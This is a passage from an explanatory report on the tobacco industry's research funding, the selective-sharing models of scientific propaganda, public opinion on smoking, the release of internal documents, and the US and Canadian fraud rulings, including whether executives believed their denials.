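In a 1974 memo, Alexander Spears, a scientist at Lorillard, wrote that the companies had historically chosen their jointly funded projects for purposes such as "public relations, political relations, position for litigation", rather than for specific scientific goals. He therefore expected the projects to rate poorly in a review of their relevance to smoking and health. The defendants answered that Spears also gave one of the CTR's purposes as "to define the effects of cigarette smoke on the human system", and that Brandt had agreed he did. They denied that Spears had implied any breach of the Frank Statement's pledges.

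Spears was describing joint research in general, and outside scientists on the CTR's board chose its ordinary grants, so his memo can't show that any given grant served a publicity purpose. But the defence's figures don't refute his account of why the companies wanted research, because they measure only how much of it the companies paid for.

The board had real but limited independence. In 1978 one of its members, Sheldon Sommers, learned that the council's lawyers had advised against funding a study of nicotine's effects on the nervous system. He protested, considered resigning, and suggested renaming the organisation the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The study received funding two months later. The defendants cite this as proof that the scientists prevailed. The scientists did prevail in this case, but it also shows that lawyers were reviewing scientific proposals closely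 enough to object to one about nicotine.

Lawyers had more influence over a separate programme, the CTR Special Projects, which ran from 1966 to 1990. The defendants acknowledged that the companies funded it for litigation and regulatory purposes. They said they had asked recipients to write "Special Project" in their acknowledgements to avoid confusion with the ordinary grants, but few readers of a medical journal would have known what the label meant.

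The council's largest animal experiments show how a sponsor can leave scientists free and still influence what the public hears. Microbiological Associates, a contract laboratory, ran two long studies in which mice inhaled smoke. By the defence's account, the first produced no lung cancer. The second produced no squamous cell carcinomas, the type then associated with smoking in humans, and no statistically significant rise in another type. In 1980 the board declined to fund a third study, and the project's director later accepted that it had been reasonable to expect another negative result.

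The CTR published the laboratory's final report word for word in 1984, with a two-paragraph foreword by Sommers. Two years later the scientists wrote in a cancer journal that they now believed smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs. This was not a strong finding, because they had relied on a less demanding statistical test than the one they had planned. The CTR paid for their time to write it up. One of the scientists, Richard Kouri, said in a 1997 affidavit that the foreword was "technically true" but "seriously misleading". The defendants replied that Kouri had not explained what was misleading about it.

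Thomas Osdene of Philip Morris had complained about these experiments in a January 1979 memo, calling the programme "misdirected since its main mission seems to be to prove that smoking causes cancer". The complaint is odd because the industry had publicly promised to find out whether smoking causes cancer. There is no evidence that the board saw his memo or acted on it.

Brandt mainly criticized the council's choice of subjects. He argued that it concentrated on the basic biology of cancer, which was remote from the question of how dangerous cigarettes were. Under cross-examination he accepted that the council and the companies between them had eventually covered every area, with "different emphases". Basic biology was respectable to fund, and some of it probably helped cancer patients. But a study of how cells divide could not show that cigarettes were dangerous, however honestly the scientist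 did it. Such studies also let the companies say that research was continuing, which most people would take to mean that scientists did not yet know whether smoking was dangerous.

### How honest studies can mislead

The philosophers of science James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner later modeled this problem mathematically in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). They simulated a community of scientists trying to find out which of two actions works better. The scientists run experiments, share the results with their colleagues and revise their beliefs. A group of policymakers runs no experiments but listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist also reads the scientists' results and passes on to the policymakers only those that, by chance, favor the worse action. Weatherall and his colleagues call this selective sharing. In many of their simulations, the scientists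 correctly identified the better action while the policymakers became confident that the other one was better.

For example, suppose twenty teams each run a small, honest study of whether smoking is harmful. Each study has a 70% chance of finding a link if smoking is harmful, and a 20% chance of finding one by coincidence if it is harmless. If smoking is in fact harmful, we would expect 14 of the studies to find a link and 6 to find nothing.

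Suppose a reader starts with even odds that smoking is harmful. A study that finds a link is 3.5 times as likely if smoking is harmful as if it isn't (0.7 ÷ 0.2), so it should multiply the reader's odds by 3.5. A study that finds no link should multiply them by 0.375 (0.3 ÷ 0.8). The industry mails out the six studies that found no link, and the reader may come across some of the others in the news.

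| Studies the reader sees | Odds that smoking is harmful | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 3.5¹⁴ × 0.375⁶ ≈ 115,000 to 1 | Over 99.99% |
| Only the 6 that found nothing | 0.375⁶ ≈ 1 to 360 | 0.3% |
| Those 6, and 3 that found a link | 3.5³ × 0.375⁶ ≈ 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Those 6, and 5 that found a link | 3.5⁵ × 0.375⁶ ≈ 1.5 to 1 | 59% |

The reader's mistake is to treat the six studies as a random sample. The scientists falsified nothing, the industry didn't alter a word, and the reader's arithmetic is correct. But a reader who knew that there were twenty studies, and that the industry would send every one that found no link, could work out that the other fourteen had found one.

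Small studies help the propagandist. If the same researchers had pooled their efforts into five studies, each four times as large, each study would have had about a 97% chance of finding the link. There would have been an 86% chance that all five found it, leaving the industry with no negative result to mail. Weatherall and his colleagues found that propaganda works best when scientists run many small studies of a weak effect. They also modelled an industry that runs its own experiments and publishes only the favourable results, and found that it too does better with many small studies than with a few large ones.

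Selective funding can mislead people without anyone hiding a result. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled scientists who use different methods, some of which tend to give results that an industry likes. The industry funds scientists who already use those methods, without bribing anyone. The money helps them publish more, and younger scientists copy the most productive people in the field. Suppose that half of a field starts with each of two methods, that funding doubles the output of one group, and that each new generation adopts the methods in proportion to the published work that uses them. The unfunded method falls from 50% of the field to 33%, then 20%, then 11%, and the field may end up wrong even though every scientist in it has been honest.

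The model of selective sharing fits secondhand smoke much better than it fits lung cancer in smokers. Selective sharing requires a supply of studies that failed to find a harm, and for lung cancer in smokers there were hardly any. The industry instead publicised other causes of lung cancer, gaps in the theory that smoking caused it, and the opinions of dissenters. For secondhand smoke, the effect was small and individual studies often had conflicting results, so the industry had more such studies to share.

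Holman and Bruner's model also fits the early science of lung cancer poorly. TIRC grants did not displace the researchers who were following smokers over time, and scientists reached a consensus within ten years of the Frank Statement. The funding probably had more effect outside science, where the companies could point out that respected universities accepted their money.

### What did the public believe?

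The polls suggest that the campaign at most slowed public acceptance of the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1954, about four in ten Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of the disease. The share reached half in 1960, about seven in ten around 1970, more than eight in ten by 1981 and more than nine in ten by the end of the 1990s. Smokers were consistently slower than non-smokers to accept the link.

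It is hard to say what the figures would have been without the campaign. Americans bought 369 billion cigarettes in 1954 and 488 billion in 1961, and consumption per adult rose by a fifth. The campaign may have contributed to this rise, but the companies were also selling new filter cigarettes, which may have reassured smokers more than any press release. The polls also measure only the views of the general public, while Panzer judged the strategy partly by its results in court and in legislatures, where a few doubtful jurors or committee members could be enough.

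In the government's fraud case, the companies argued that their statements about disease could not have influenced smokers, because nobody had believed them. Their expert was the economist Kip Viscusi, who had analysed a 1985 survey of more than 3,000 Americans. The interviewers asked how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was about 43, and the average among smokers was 37. Viscusi put the true figure at 5 to 10 and concluded that people overestimated the danger. Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants summarised his testimony as showing that awareness had long since reached "saturation".

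The psychologists Paul Slovic and Neil Weinstein, who testified for the government, thought that such answers showed much less than Viscusi supposed. Few people have a number in mind before an interviewer asks for one, so someone who says 43 may only mean "a lot". The answer also depends on the wording. When Slovic's respondents had to divide deaths among a list of causes, they gave lower figures for lung cancer.

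Smokers can also believe that smoking is dangerous without thinking that they are in much danger themselves. Weinstein found that smokers rate their own risk below that of other smokers. Many young smokers expect to stop within a few years, before any harm is done, and most underestimate how hard that will be. In one survey that Slovic analysed, more than 85% of adult smokers said they would not start if they had the choice again, which suggests that they had not understood what they were taking on when they started.

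The defendants replied that neither psychologist had studied the effect of any company statement. Weinstein had not examined what smokers saw or heard about the risks, and could not confirm that better information would have changed their decisions. Slovic's main thesis was that people start smoking because of feelings rather than information about risk. The defendants asked how a misleading statement about risk could have mattered if that were true.

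They were right that the government lacked direct evidence of the statements' effects, but Slovic's theory supports their case less than they thought. If feelings keep people smoking, a reassurance can work by making a smoker less worried, even if it doesn't change his estimate of the risk. Weissman had proposed this kind of reassurance in 1964. Viscusi's survey is good evidence that by 1985 most Americans had heard that smoking causes lung cancer and took the warning seriously. It doesn't show what smokers believed in 1955 or 1965, when the polls were much more divided and many of the people dying of lung cancer in 1985 were already smoking.

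## How did the internal documents come out, and what did the courts decide?

Until the 1990s, people who sued cigarette companies rarely saw many of the companies' internal documents. American smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims between 1954 and 1994. Only two plaintiffs won, and higher courts reversed both decisions.

Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) argue in *Decades of Deceit* that the companies won in court largely because they kept their internal documents hidden. All three represented Minnesota against the industry, so their account is partisan, though heavily documented. They cite a 1960 trial in which the judge was sure the jury thought smoking had not been proven to cause the plaintiff's cancer. Reynolds already had Claude Teague's 1953 survey in its files, and they say such documents would "surely" have changed the verdict. That is too confident, since Teague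 was mostly reviewing published research. But the case also depended on whether a manufacturer could have foreseen the danger, and the survey would have been awkward for Reynolds on that point.

In 1970, David Hardy, one of the industry's outside lawyers, warned Brown & Williamson that damaging statements by a company's own employees would undoubtedly have a "devastating" effect on judge and jury.

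By the 1980s the companies were arguing that everyone knew the risks and that smokers had chosen to take them, but they still didn't concede that the risks were real. As late as 1998 Geoffrey Bible, the head of Philip Morris, testified that everybody in the world believed smoking causes disease, and that he did not know whether anybody had died of it.

The tobacco companies also made lawsuits ruinously expensive. A lawyer for Reynolds wrote in 1988, paraphrasing General Patton, that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money. Plaintiffs in New Jersey obtained thousands of pages of internal papers in the 1980s, but their law firm asked to withdraw in 1993 after ten years of litigation. In 1992, the legal scholar Robert Rabin thought new lawsuits were unlikely to uncover egregious evidence of a cover-up.

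### The leak, and Liggett's defection

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, copied about 4,000 pages of documents from the company and its British affiliates. The documents became public in 1994. That year an anonymous sender supplied a set to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *The move to open* recounts that Glantz put them in the university library to protect them and let other researchers use them. Brown & Williamson sued to have them removed. A California court ruled against the company in May 1995, and the Journal of the American Medical Association published a series of articles on the documents that July.

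These were a few thousand pages that one man had chosen to copy, mostly about one corporate group. That was still more than the 1,350 pages Brown & Williamson had handed over in all its earlier lawsuits.

Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, broke with the others in 1997. It settled with 22 states, agreed to help them against its competitors, and admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. The industry could no longer present a united front. The admission doesn't show that anyone at Liggett had changed their mind about the science, since it came with a legal settlement and people there had privately accepted a strong case against tobacco in 1958.

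### Minnesota and the lawyers' files

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield sued the industry in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies could not easily defend themselves by arguing that smokers had chosen to smoke, because the state was suing over its own costs. They offered the documents they had produced in earlier cases, but Minnesota's lawyers insisted on a new search.

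| Company | Pages produced in earlier cases | Pages produced for Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| British American Tobacco group | None | Several million |
| All defendants | Several million | About 35 million |

The companies resisted at each step. Their lawyers claimed not to know what Minnesota meant by "addictive", "safer cigarettes" or "smoking and health". The companies also fought for sixteen months to withhold the indexes to their own files. Reynolds alone said it had spent $90 million on its indexes. The judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ordered them to hand over the basic entries. He calculated that without them, five lawyers reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day would take nine years to read nine million pages. At that rate, the 35 million pages the companies eventually produced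 would have taken about 37 years.

The hardest fight was over legal privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. A laboratory report does not qualify merely because someone sent a lawyer a copy, but the companies claimed privilege for more than 230,000 documents, including scientific papers on the dangers of smoking. Edward Cleary, who supervised lawyers' professional conduct in Minnesota, explained that putting lawyers in charge of research let a company withhold bad findings as confidences between lawyer and client and present good ones as the results of scientific inquiry.

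Privilege does not protect a client who uses a lawyer to commit or hide a crime or fraud. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that Minnesota had shown enough to invoke this exception. He cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. After further review the court ordered the companies to release about 39,000 documents, roughly a sixth of those they had tried to withhold. On 6 April 1998, with the trial under way, the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. *DOC RELEASE...State's attorneys get doctors 3 years later* (McCallum, 1998) reported that the companies delivered more than a hundred boxes that afternoon.

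One of the documents was the 1969 memo in which Reynolds's research director, Murray Senkus, offered to remove reports from the files. The Associated Press' *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted* noted that nothing presented in court that day suggested Reynolds had removed any. The federal government later claimed that Reynolds had already destroyed some of Alan Rodgman's reports.

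Other papers were abroad. Philip Morris did not search the files of its foreign affiliates, including the Cologne laboratory, and Fitzpatrick called this "an egregious attempt to hide information". Thomas Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination when lawyers asked about his notes about sending documents to Cologne. American Tobacco never fully obeyed orders to produce its research. Nobody outside the company learned what the missing material contained, but as a penalty Fitzpatrick told the jurors that they could assume it was unfavourable to the company.

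The two sides settled on 8 May 1998, before the jury reached a verdict. The companies agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. They also had to keep their documents open to the public at depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England.

In November the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states. They agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years, limit their marketing and put their documents on websites. By settling, the states gave up the chance of a court ruling on whether the companies had committed fraud.

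### The federal fraud case

The US government sought such a ruling in 1999, when it sued nine manufacturers and parent companies, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. It sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which forbids running an enterprise through a pattern of certain crimes, including fraud by mail or broadcast. An enterprise can be an informal group, so the government could treat the companies and their joint bodies as a single enterprise. It alleged 148 acts of mail and wire fraud.

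Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months from September 2004, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006 Kessler ruled, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, that the defendants had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers. It had seven parts:

1. They falsely denied that smoking harms health.
2. They falsely denied that nicotine and smoking are addictive.
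3. They falsely denied designing cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction.
4. They falsely presented light and low-tar cigarettes as delivering less tar and nicotine, and so as less dangerous.
5. They falsely denied marketing to young people.
6. They falsely denied that secondhand smoke causes disease.
7. They suppressed documents and research to keep the truth from the public and to protect themselves in court.

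The fraud in the fifth finding was what the companies said about their marketing to young people, not the marketing itself. Kessler also blamed the industry's lawyers, who she said had "played an absolutely central role" in the scheme.

She rejected one of the gravest charges, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes, because the government had not proved it. The companies had an understanding to share any such discovery, but that does not prove they had a safer cigarette that would have worked and decided not to sell it.

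Kessler imposed no order on Liggett or the two trade bodies. She found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy through its admissions and its help to the states, and the trade bodies were shutting down.

The companies escaped any large payment. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that the government had wanted $280 billion of the industry's past profits. In February 2005, halfway through the trial, an appeals court ruled that this part of RICO allowed judges only to prevent future violations. Government lawyers then asked for a $130 billion programme to help smokers quit, but at the end of the trial they cut their demands to $14.5 billion on orders from political appointees. Kessler refused even the smaller programme, because helping people who were already addicted would repair the effects of past fraud, which the appeals court's ruling did not allow.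 For similar reasons she refused a national anti-smoking campaign and a plan to fine companies $3,000 for each young smoker above a yearly target. She also turned down an outside monitor with powers to investigate and restructure the companies.

She did order the manufacturers other than Liggett to stop making false statements about cigarettes, to drop words such as "light" and "low tar", to keep their litigation documents public, and to publish corrections.

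In 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld nearly all of the ruling, including the finding that the companies had intended to deceive. It dismissed the two trade bodies from the case and sent four parts of the order back to Kessler. It did not decide whether the denials about youth marketing broke the law. Appeal judges may overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if the findings are clearly wrong, so their agreement supports those findings less strongly than a fresh review of the evidence would have.

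The corrective statements took much longer to appear. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* gives the dates. Newspaper and television advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, more than eleven years after Kessler ordered them. Further rulings in 2018 extended the statements to company websites and cigarette packs. Signs in about 200,000 shops required another order, in December 2022, and were due to stay up from October 2023 to June 2025.

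The companies' appeals caused much of the delay, but the companies were right about the shop signs. Kessler's original order required displays at least thirty inches high on shop counters. The appeals court found that she had not considered the cost to shopkeepers, who were not parties to the case and had no chance to object.

### The Canadian judgments

In Quebec, two groups of smokers began class actions in 1998 against Canada's three main manufacturers: Imperial Tobacco Canada; Rothmans, Benson & Hedges; and JTI-Macdonald. One group had cancer or emphysema and the other was addicted. Justice Brian Riordan ruled for both groups in *Létourneau v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2015) and awarded more than C$15 billion. According to a law firm's summary, *Historic Quebec lawsuit against tobacco companies*, he found that the companies had known of the dangers and had conspired from 1962 to keep smokers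 from learning of them. He increased Imperial's punitive damages by 50%, partly because it had destroyed scientific documents.

The Quebec Court of Appeal upheld the award on 1 March 2019 in *Imperial Tobacco Canada c. Conseil québécois sur le tabac et la santé*. Within three weeks, all three companies obtained protection from their creditors, which suspended payment for six years.

In *Imperial Tobacco Canada Limited* (2025), a judge of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice approved a C$32.5 billion settlement of every tobacco claim in Canada against the three companies and their parent companies. The Quebec smokers with cancer or emphysema, or their estates, share C$4.1 billion, and people with the same diseases elsewhere in Canada share C$2.5 billion. Another C$1 billion goes to a foundation for research on tobacco-related disease. Davies' *Historic tobacco industry CCAA plans implemented*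 puts the provinces' and territories' share at about C$24 billion over two decades. Payments began in August 2025, but the court did not approve the rules for setting up the foundation until August 2026, in *Imperial Tobacco Canada Limited et al v. JTI-Macdonald Corp. et al* (2026).

At the Ontario hearing, Ontario's lawyer told the judge that the Quebec case had dated public knowledge of smoking's risks to March 1996. She argued that anyone who started smoking after the public knew had no claim, and the judge accepted her reasoning. That date is more than ten years after the 1985 survey the American companies relied on when they claimed that smokers had long known the risks. The two can be reconciled, because a court may require the public to have more than a vague sense of danger before it decides that a company's duty to warn has lapsed.

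The Canadian Cancer Society also asked the Ontario Superior Court of Justice to make the companies publish internal documents they had given to Ontario and New Brunswick in confidence. The judge replied that he could approve or reject the settlement but not rewrite it. Canada therefore got a large payment without the kind of disclosure Minnesota had insisted on.

### What the archive can and cannot show

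Most researchers now read the papers in an online archive, which the UCSF Industry Documents Library opened in 2002 with money from a foundation that the 1998 settlement created. Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* gives a total of over 26 million documents, but this includes papers from opioid, chemical and other companies. Glantz earlier counted 17.9 million documents in the tobacco archive, 2.9 million of them from the e-cigarette maker Juul. In 2026, Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public* put the Juul papers at 4.9 million. If nothing else has changed much, the tobacco archive now has about 20 million documents, of which roughly 15 million bear on the older dispute over cigarettes.

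The archive is very good evidence of who wrote what, and when, but much weaker evidence of what most people in a company thought. If only one document in 100,000 contained a damning sentence, 15 million documents would still yield 150 of them, enough to fill a book. To find out how common a view was, a researcher would have to sample documents at random or read everything from one office over several years.

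Researchers usually search by keyword and follow the names they find. *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations* started with terms such as "pesticide", found nearly 300,000 documents and kept about 2,000. This is a sensible way to reconstruct what companies did about pesticides. But a search for "cancer" and "deny" will find the people who wrote about denial, and will probably miss a chemist who thought the mouse experiments were bad science and said so in a routine report.

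Lawyers suing the companies asked for papers on health, nicotine and marketing because they hoped to prove wrongdoing, so the archive is not a fair sample of what the companies spent their time on. It also has little about firms outside the settlements, such as Japan Tobacco, as *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* points out.

Missing papers probably bias the archive in the companies' favour, since the companies had every reason to keep memos that would help them in court. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its findings as conservative because the companies had a history of destroying documents. The companies still withhold some papers as privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* says these include drafts of company presentations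 to a scientific committee, and cautions that documents alone can't prove the companies' lobbying changed the committee's report.

Some of what researchers most want to know was never written down. In his notes, Osdene allowed colleagues to telephone Cologne, and employees who expected a lawsuit had good reason to talk instead of write. A frank memo from the 1950s is therefore a better guide to its author's opinions than a careful one from the 1990s. Sincere belief also left few records, because an executive who thought cigarettes were harmless had little reason to write a memo saying he meant what he told the newspapers.

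## Did the executives believe what they said?

Few people in the industry wrote down what they believed, so the American courts had to infer it. They had to address the question because fraud by mail or broadcast requires a specific intent to deceive. A company does not commit fraud if it makes a false statement by mistake, or if its spokesman sincerely rejects what its chemists have told him.

### The case for sincerity

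Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants relied on two rules of American law. Good faith is a complete defence to mail fraud, and an honest opinion is not fraud even if it is wrong. The exhibits showed what chemists, lawyers and publicists had written to each other, but the companies argued that no witness or document showed that anyone who publicly called the link between smoking and disease unproven had privately thought otherwise.

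They also denied that rejecting a scientific consensus is dishonest. Even if the Surgeon General's report settled the matter for most scientists in 1964, others could remain unconvinced, as P. R. J. Burch did in the 1970s.

The companies' best example was James Bowling of Philip Morris, who told the television programme 60 Minutes in 1973 that smoking was not addictive. The government could show that other people at the company thought it was. The companies replied that this was not evidence of what Bowling thought, and that only his own state of mind could make his answer fraudulent.

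R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) compared the companies' files to a newspaper's. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the paper had printed an advertisement containing errors that its own news stories would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that having those stories in the files did not show that the paper knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to know. Reynolds added that any serious scientific dispute will divide a company's own staff. It argued that if a court may treat one side's view as the company's knowledge, a spokesman who sincerely holds the other view will be treated as a liar.

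An argument over Robert DiMarco, Reynolds's head of research, shows how hard internal papers can be to interpret. The government cited memos from 1982 and 1983 as evidence that DiMarco had accepted that smoking causes disease, and that three colleagues had responded with a "re-education campaign". Juchatz, one of the three, testified that it was "nonsense" to suggest that DiMarco had been "flipped", and said that he had worried about whether the company could support an advertising claim that one cigarette was safer than another. DiMarco testified that the legal department had never run his department. Both men had worked for Reynolds and had reason to defend it, but their account is possible.

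The defence is logically sound, but it would have protected an insincere executive who kept his opinions to himself as well as a sincere one. People who deceive the public seldom admit it to colleagues, and the industry's lawyers had warned in 1970 how much damage employees' own words could do in court.

### Why collective knowledge was disputed

The government's lawyers helped the defence by saying at the start of the trial that they would not focus on whether a particular representative knew a statement was false. They called that question "immaterial" and relied instead on collective knowledge, the sum of what a company's employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it.

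Suppose one chemist knows that the smoke from a company's cigarettes contains a certain compound, and another knows that this compound gives mice tumours. A press officer who has met neither of them writes that nothing in the smoke has ever harmed an animal. Together, the two chemists know enough to see that the statement is false. But neither of them made it, and the press officer believes it, so nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

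Courts had good reason to combine what different employees knew in some cases, since a firm could otherwise escape its duties by dividing information among its staff. In a 1987 case involving the Bank of New England, an appeals court allowed the bank's knowledge to be assembled this way but still asked whether some employee had acted wilfully. Combining what employees know doesn't create an intention that none of them has.

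Judge Kessler went further than the 1987 court. Philip Morris USA's *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* quotes her ruling that a company is liable when it "collectively knew" that its statements were false, even if nobody can determine what the speaker was thinking. She feared that having to examine each employee's state of mind would make it almost impossible to sue a large company for fraud.

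On appeal the government dropped the theory and accepted that someone with authority to act for the company must have intended to defraud. The companies said this should end the case, because the government had built its trial around the wrong test. R.J. Reynolds later complained that the change had deprived it of the chance to show what its speakers believed.

That complaint is overstated. The Department of Justice's *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America* argued in one section that employees and agents of every defendant had the specific intent to defraud. The companies answered the allegations about named people in their own brief, which they filed almost a year before Kessler ruled.

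### The appeal court's answer

In 2009 the D.C. Circuit said that it was "dubious" about collective intent, but it did not decide whether the theory was valid. It upheld the verdict on a different line of reasoning, which it also found in Kessler's opinion:

1. A company intends to deceive only if some person in it does. A court must therefore look at the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved the statement.
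2. People rarely reveal their state of mind directly, so a court may infer it from the circumstances.
3. Research on disease, nicotine and compensation was essential to the companies' planning, product design and advertising, and people throughout the companies knew and accepted the results.
4. Most of the false statements came from chief executives, vice-presidents, heads of research and other senior people, who could be expected to know about this work. Colleagues had told some of them directly.
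5. A judge could therefore infer that these people knew that they were contradicting what their companies had learned. The law then treats their intent as the company's.

Kessler had been blunter, calling it "absurd to believe" that such senior people had no knowledge that their statements were false.

The rule in the first step also applies to people who did not make the statements themselves. Kessler found that the companies had never told the Tobacco Institute that nicotine was a drug thought to make smoking addictive. Reynolds cited this as a reason not to attribute the companies' knowledge to the institute's staff, and some of the staff may well have believed their press releases. But the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* points out that the companies' chief executives sat on the institute's executive committee, which had the final say over its statements.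 A chief executive who approved a statement he knew to be false would have committed fraud, even if the press officer believed it.

The fifth step is the hardest to defend, because an executive can know exactly what his scientists concluded and still think they are wrong. Reynolds argued that the courts needed evidence that the speakers had both seen the contrary research and agreed with it.

The best evidence on this point came from William Farone, a scientist whom Philip Morris hired in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette. He testified that he had never talked with a scientist at the company who said that smoking does not cause disease. He also testified that no executive had challenged the scientific evidence when talking to him, and that they had generally talked about how to respond to it. He thought that hiring him to work on a less hazardous cigarette was an implicit admission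 that existing cigarettes caused disease.

Kessler found Farone impressive and credible. His testimony is more useful than a chemist's memo because it describes how executives talked in private, where someone who thought the science was wrong would have had every reason to say so. But Farone was one witness, testifying for the government about conversations from many years earlier, and he could speak only about Philip Morris from 1976 onward. An executive may also keep quiet in front of an expert without being persuaded. Nor does Farone's job show what managers believed, since a company might develop a safer cigarette because its customers are worried.

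The companies did little to contest these findings on appeal. Their lawyer told the judges that the companies disagreed with Kessler's findings of fact but were bringing only legal challenges. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

### Where reckless indifference fits

The D.C. Circuit gave a second reason for upholding the verdict. The dangers were so widely known in the companies that executives who denied them had "at least acted with reckless disregard" for the truth, which is enough for fraud. An executive who simply repeated the approved line, without ever considering whether cigarettes cause cancer, could therefore be liable even with no settled belief on the question.

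This explanation fits large organisations better than the idea of an executive who says what he knows to be false. A chief executive may receive a statement that lawyers have checked and publicists have edited. He can sign it without reading the research, and may prefer not to read it.

The government argued that the companies had made statements about secondhand smoke to improve their profits, without regard to whether the statements were true. The companies replied that a profit motive can't turn a true statement into a fraud, and that if it could, almost anything a business said could be criminal. They were right. Indifference to the truth matters only once someone has shown that the statement was false or misleading, which was much easier to do for lung cancer in 1975 than for secondhand smoke in 1985.

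They also said that Kessler had found no arrangement for keeping executives uninformed. But Brown & Williamson had a policy of accepting only half-page research summaries. The policy was meant to protect the company in court, and it would also have made it easier for its executives to stay ignorant.

### Cullman, Wakeham and Kloepfer

The D.C. Circuit's clearest example of direct evidence concerned Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris. In a televised interview in 1971, Cullman denied that cigarettes were a hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although Helmut Wakeham, the company's vice-president for research, had given him information to the contrary two years earlier. Cullman also said, "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous." The companies answered that this sentence did not prove he believed the opposite, and that the government had cited no testimony about his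 intent.

Cullman conceded on air that women who smoke have smaller babies, but he said the babies were just as healthy and that some women would prefer smaller ones. He evidently knew about one of the main findings and had a way to make it sound harmless. He may have been deceiving his audience, or he may have convinced himself that it was harmless. Either way, he left out what his own head of research had told him.

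The finding about Cullman concerns pregnancy, so it doesn't settle what he thought about lung cancer. But in 1970 he agreed that animal research in Europe would be safer for the company than research at home, which suggests he thought some of the results might be bad. In 1977 the company's assistant general counsel, Alexander Holtzman, sent him what the court called a "warning" that a research project jointly sponsored by several of the companies had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema.

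Wakeham's own words are harder to interpret. In a presentation to Philip Morris's research committee in November 1961, he said that practically every class of compound in smoke contained carcinogens, and he proposed work on a cigarette with fewer of them. In 1976 he told a British television interviewer that nothing found in smoke was present at a harmful concentration. When the interviewer pressed him, he said anything could be considered harmful, even apple sauce, if you got too much of it.

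The two statements can both be true, since a substance can cause cancer at a high dose and do no measurable harm at a low one. Many scientists in 1961 thought that the known carcinogens in smoke were too scarce to explain its effects. By 1976, however, overwhelming evidence showed that people who smoked normal amounts developed lung cancer much more often than nonsmokers. Wakeham did not need to know which compound was responsible to see that smokers were getting a harmful dose of something. A scientist in his position could hardly have missed this, so his answer was at best evasive.

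William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's vice-president for public relations, wrote to its president, Earle Clements, that because of its basic position the industry could be accused of selling cigarettes through "false or misleading statements", and that there might even be a finding against it. The D.C. Circuit treated this as an admission. His statement reads more naturally as a warning about what a court or regulator might decide, which he could have given even if he believed the industry's position. The companies pointed out that a document cited by the government showed Kloepfer describing the question of causation as "far from decided".

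Kloepfer's warning is still good evidence that he knew the position might mislead people. A sincere publicist who received such a warning, or wrote one, would have checked whether the charge was true. The institute kept defending the same position for years. This supports a finding of reckless indifference better than a finding that Kloepfer knew smoking causes cancer.

### The seven chief executives in 1994

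On 14 April 1994 the heads of six American cigarette companies and U.S. Tobacco, which made smokeless products, testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each man whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. All but James Johnston of Reynolds said they believed it was not. Johnston said that cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction because they do not intoxicate.

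Wyden's wording made perjury very hard to prove. A witness commits perjury only if he says something under oath that he does not believe. If Wyden had asked whether nicotine was addictive, prosecutors could at least have begun by showing that the answers were false. Because he asked what each witness believed, an answer could be false only if it misstated that belief.

Representative Martin Meehan asked the Justice Department to investigate later that year. The department ended its inquiry in 1999 without charging any of the seven, and it published no detailed explanation. A case would have been hard to prove. Prosecutors would have had to show, beyond reasonable doubt and for each man separately, that he privately considered nicotine addictive in the sense he had used the word. Jack Henningfield, one of the government's own addiction experts, later conceded in the civil case that there was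 no evidence that the companies believed smoking was addictive under the classic definition.

The different standards of proof also help explain why the government could win a civil fraud case after dropping the perjury inquiry. In the civil case, it had to show only that fraud was more likely than not. Evidence that made it 75% likely that an executive had disbelieved his own statement would be enough for civil fraud but far too weak for a criminal conviction.

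Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, made the most direct accusation against any of the seven. In a 1996 television interview, he said that the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had committed perjury and had spoken of being in the business of delivering nicotine. Brown & Williamson disputed Wigand's account, and Sandefur died that year. If Wigand was right, Sandefur knew that his customers were buying nicotine. That would make his testimony misleading, but he could still have told himself that "addictive" was the wrong word for it.

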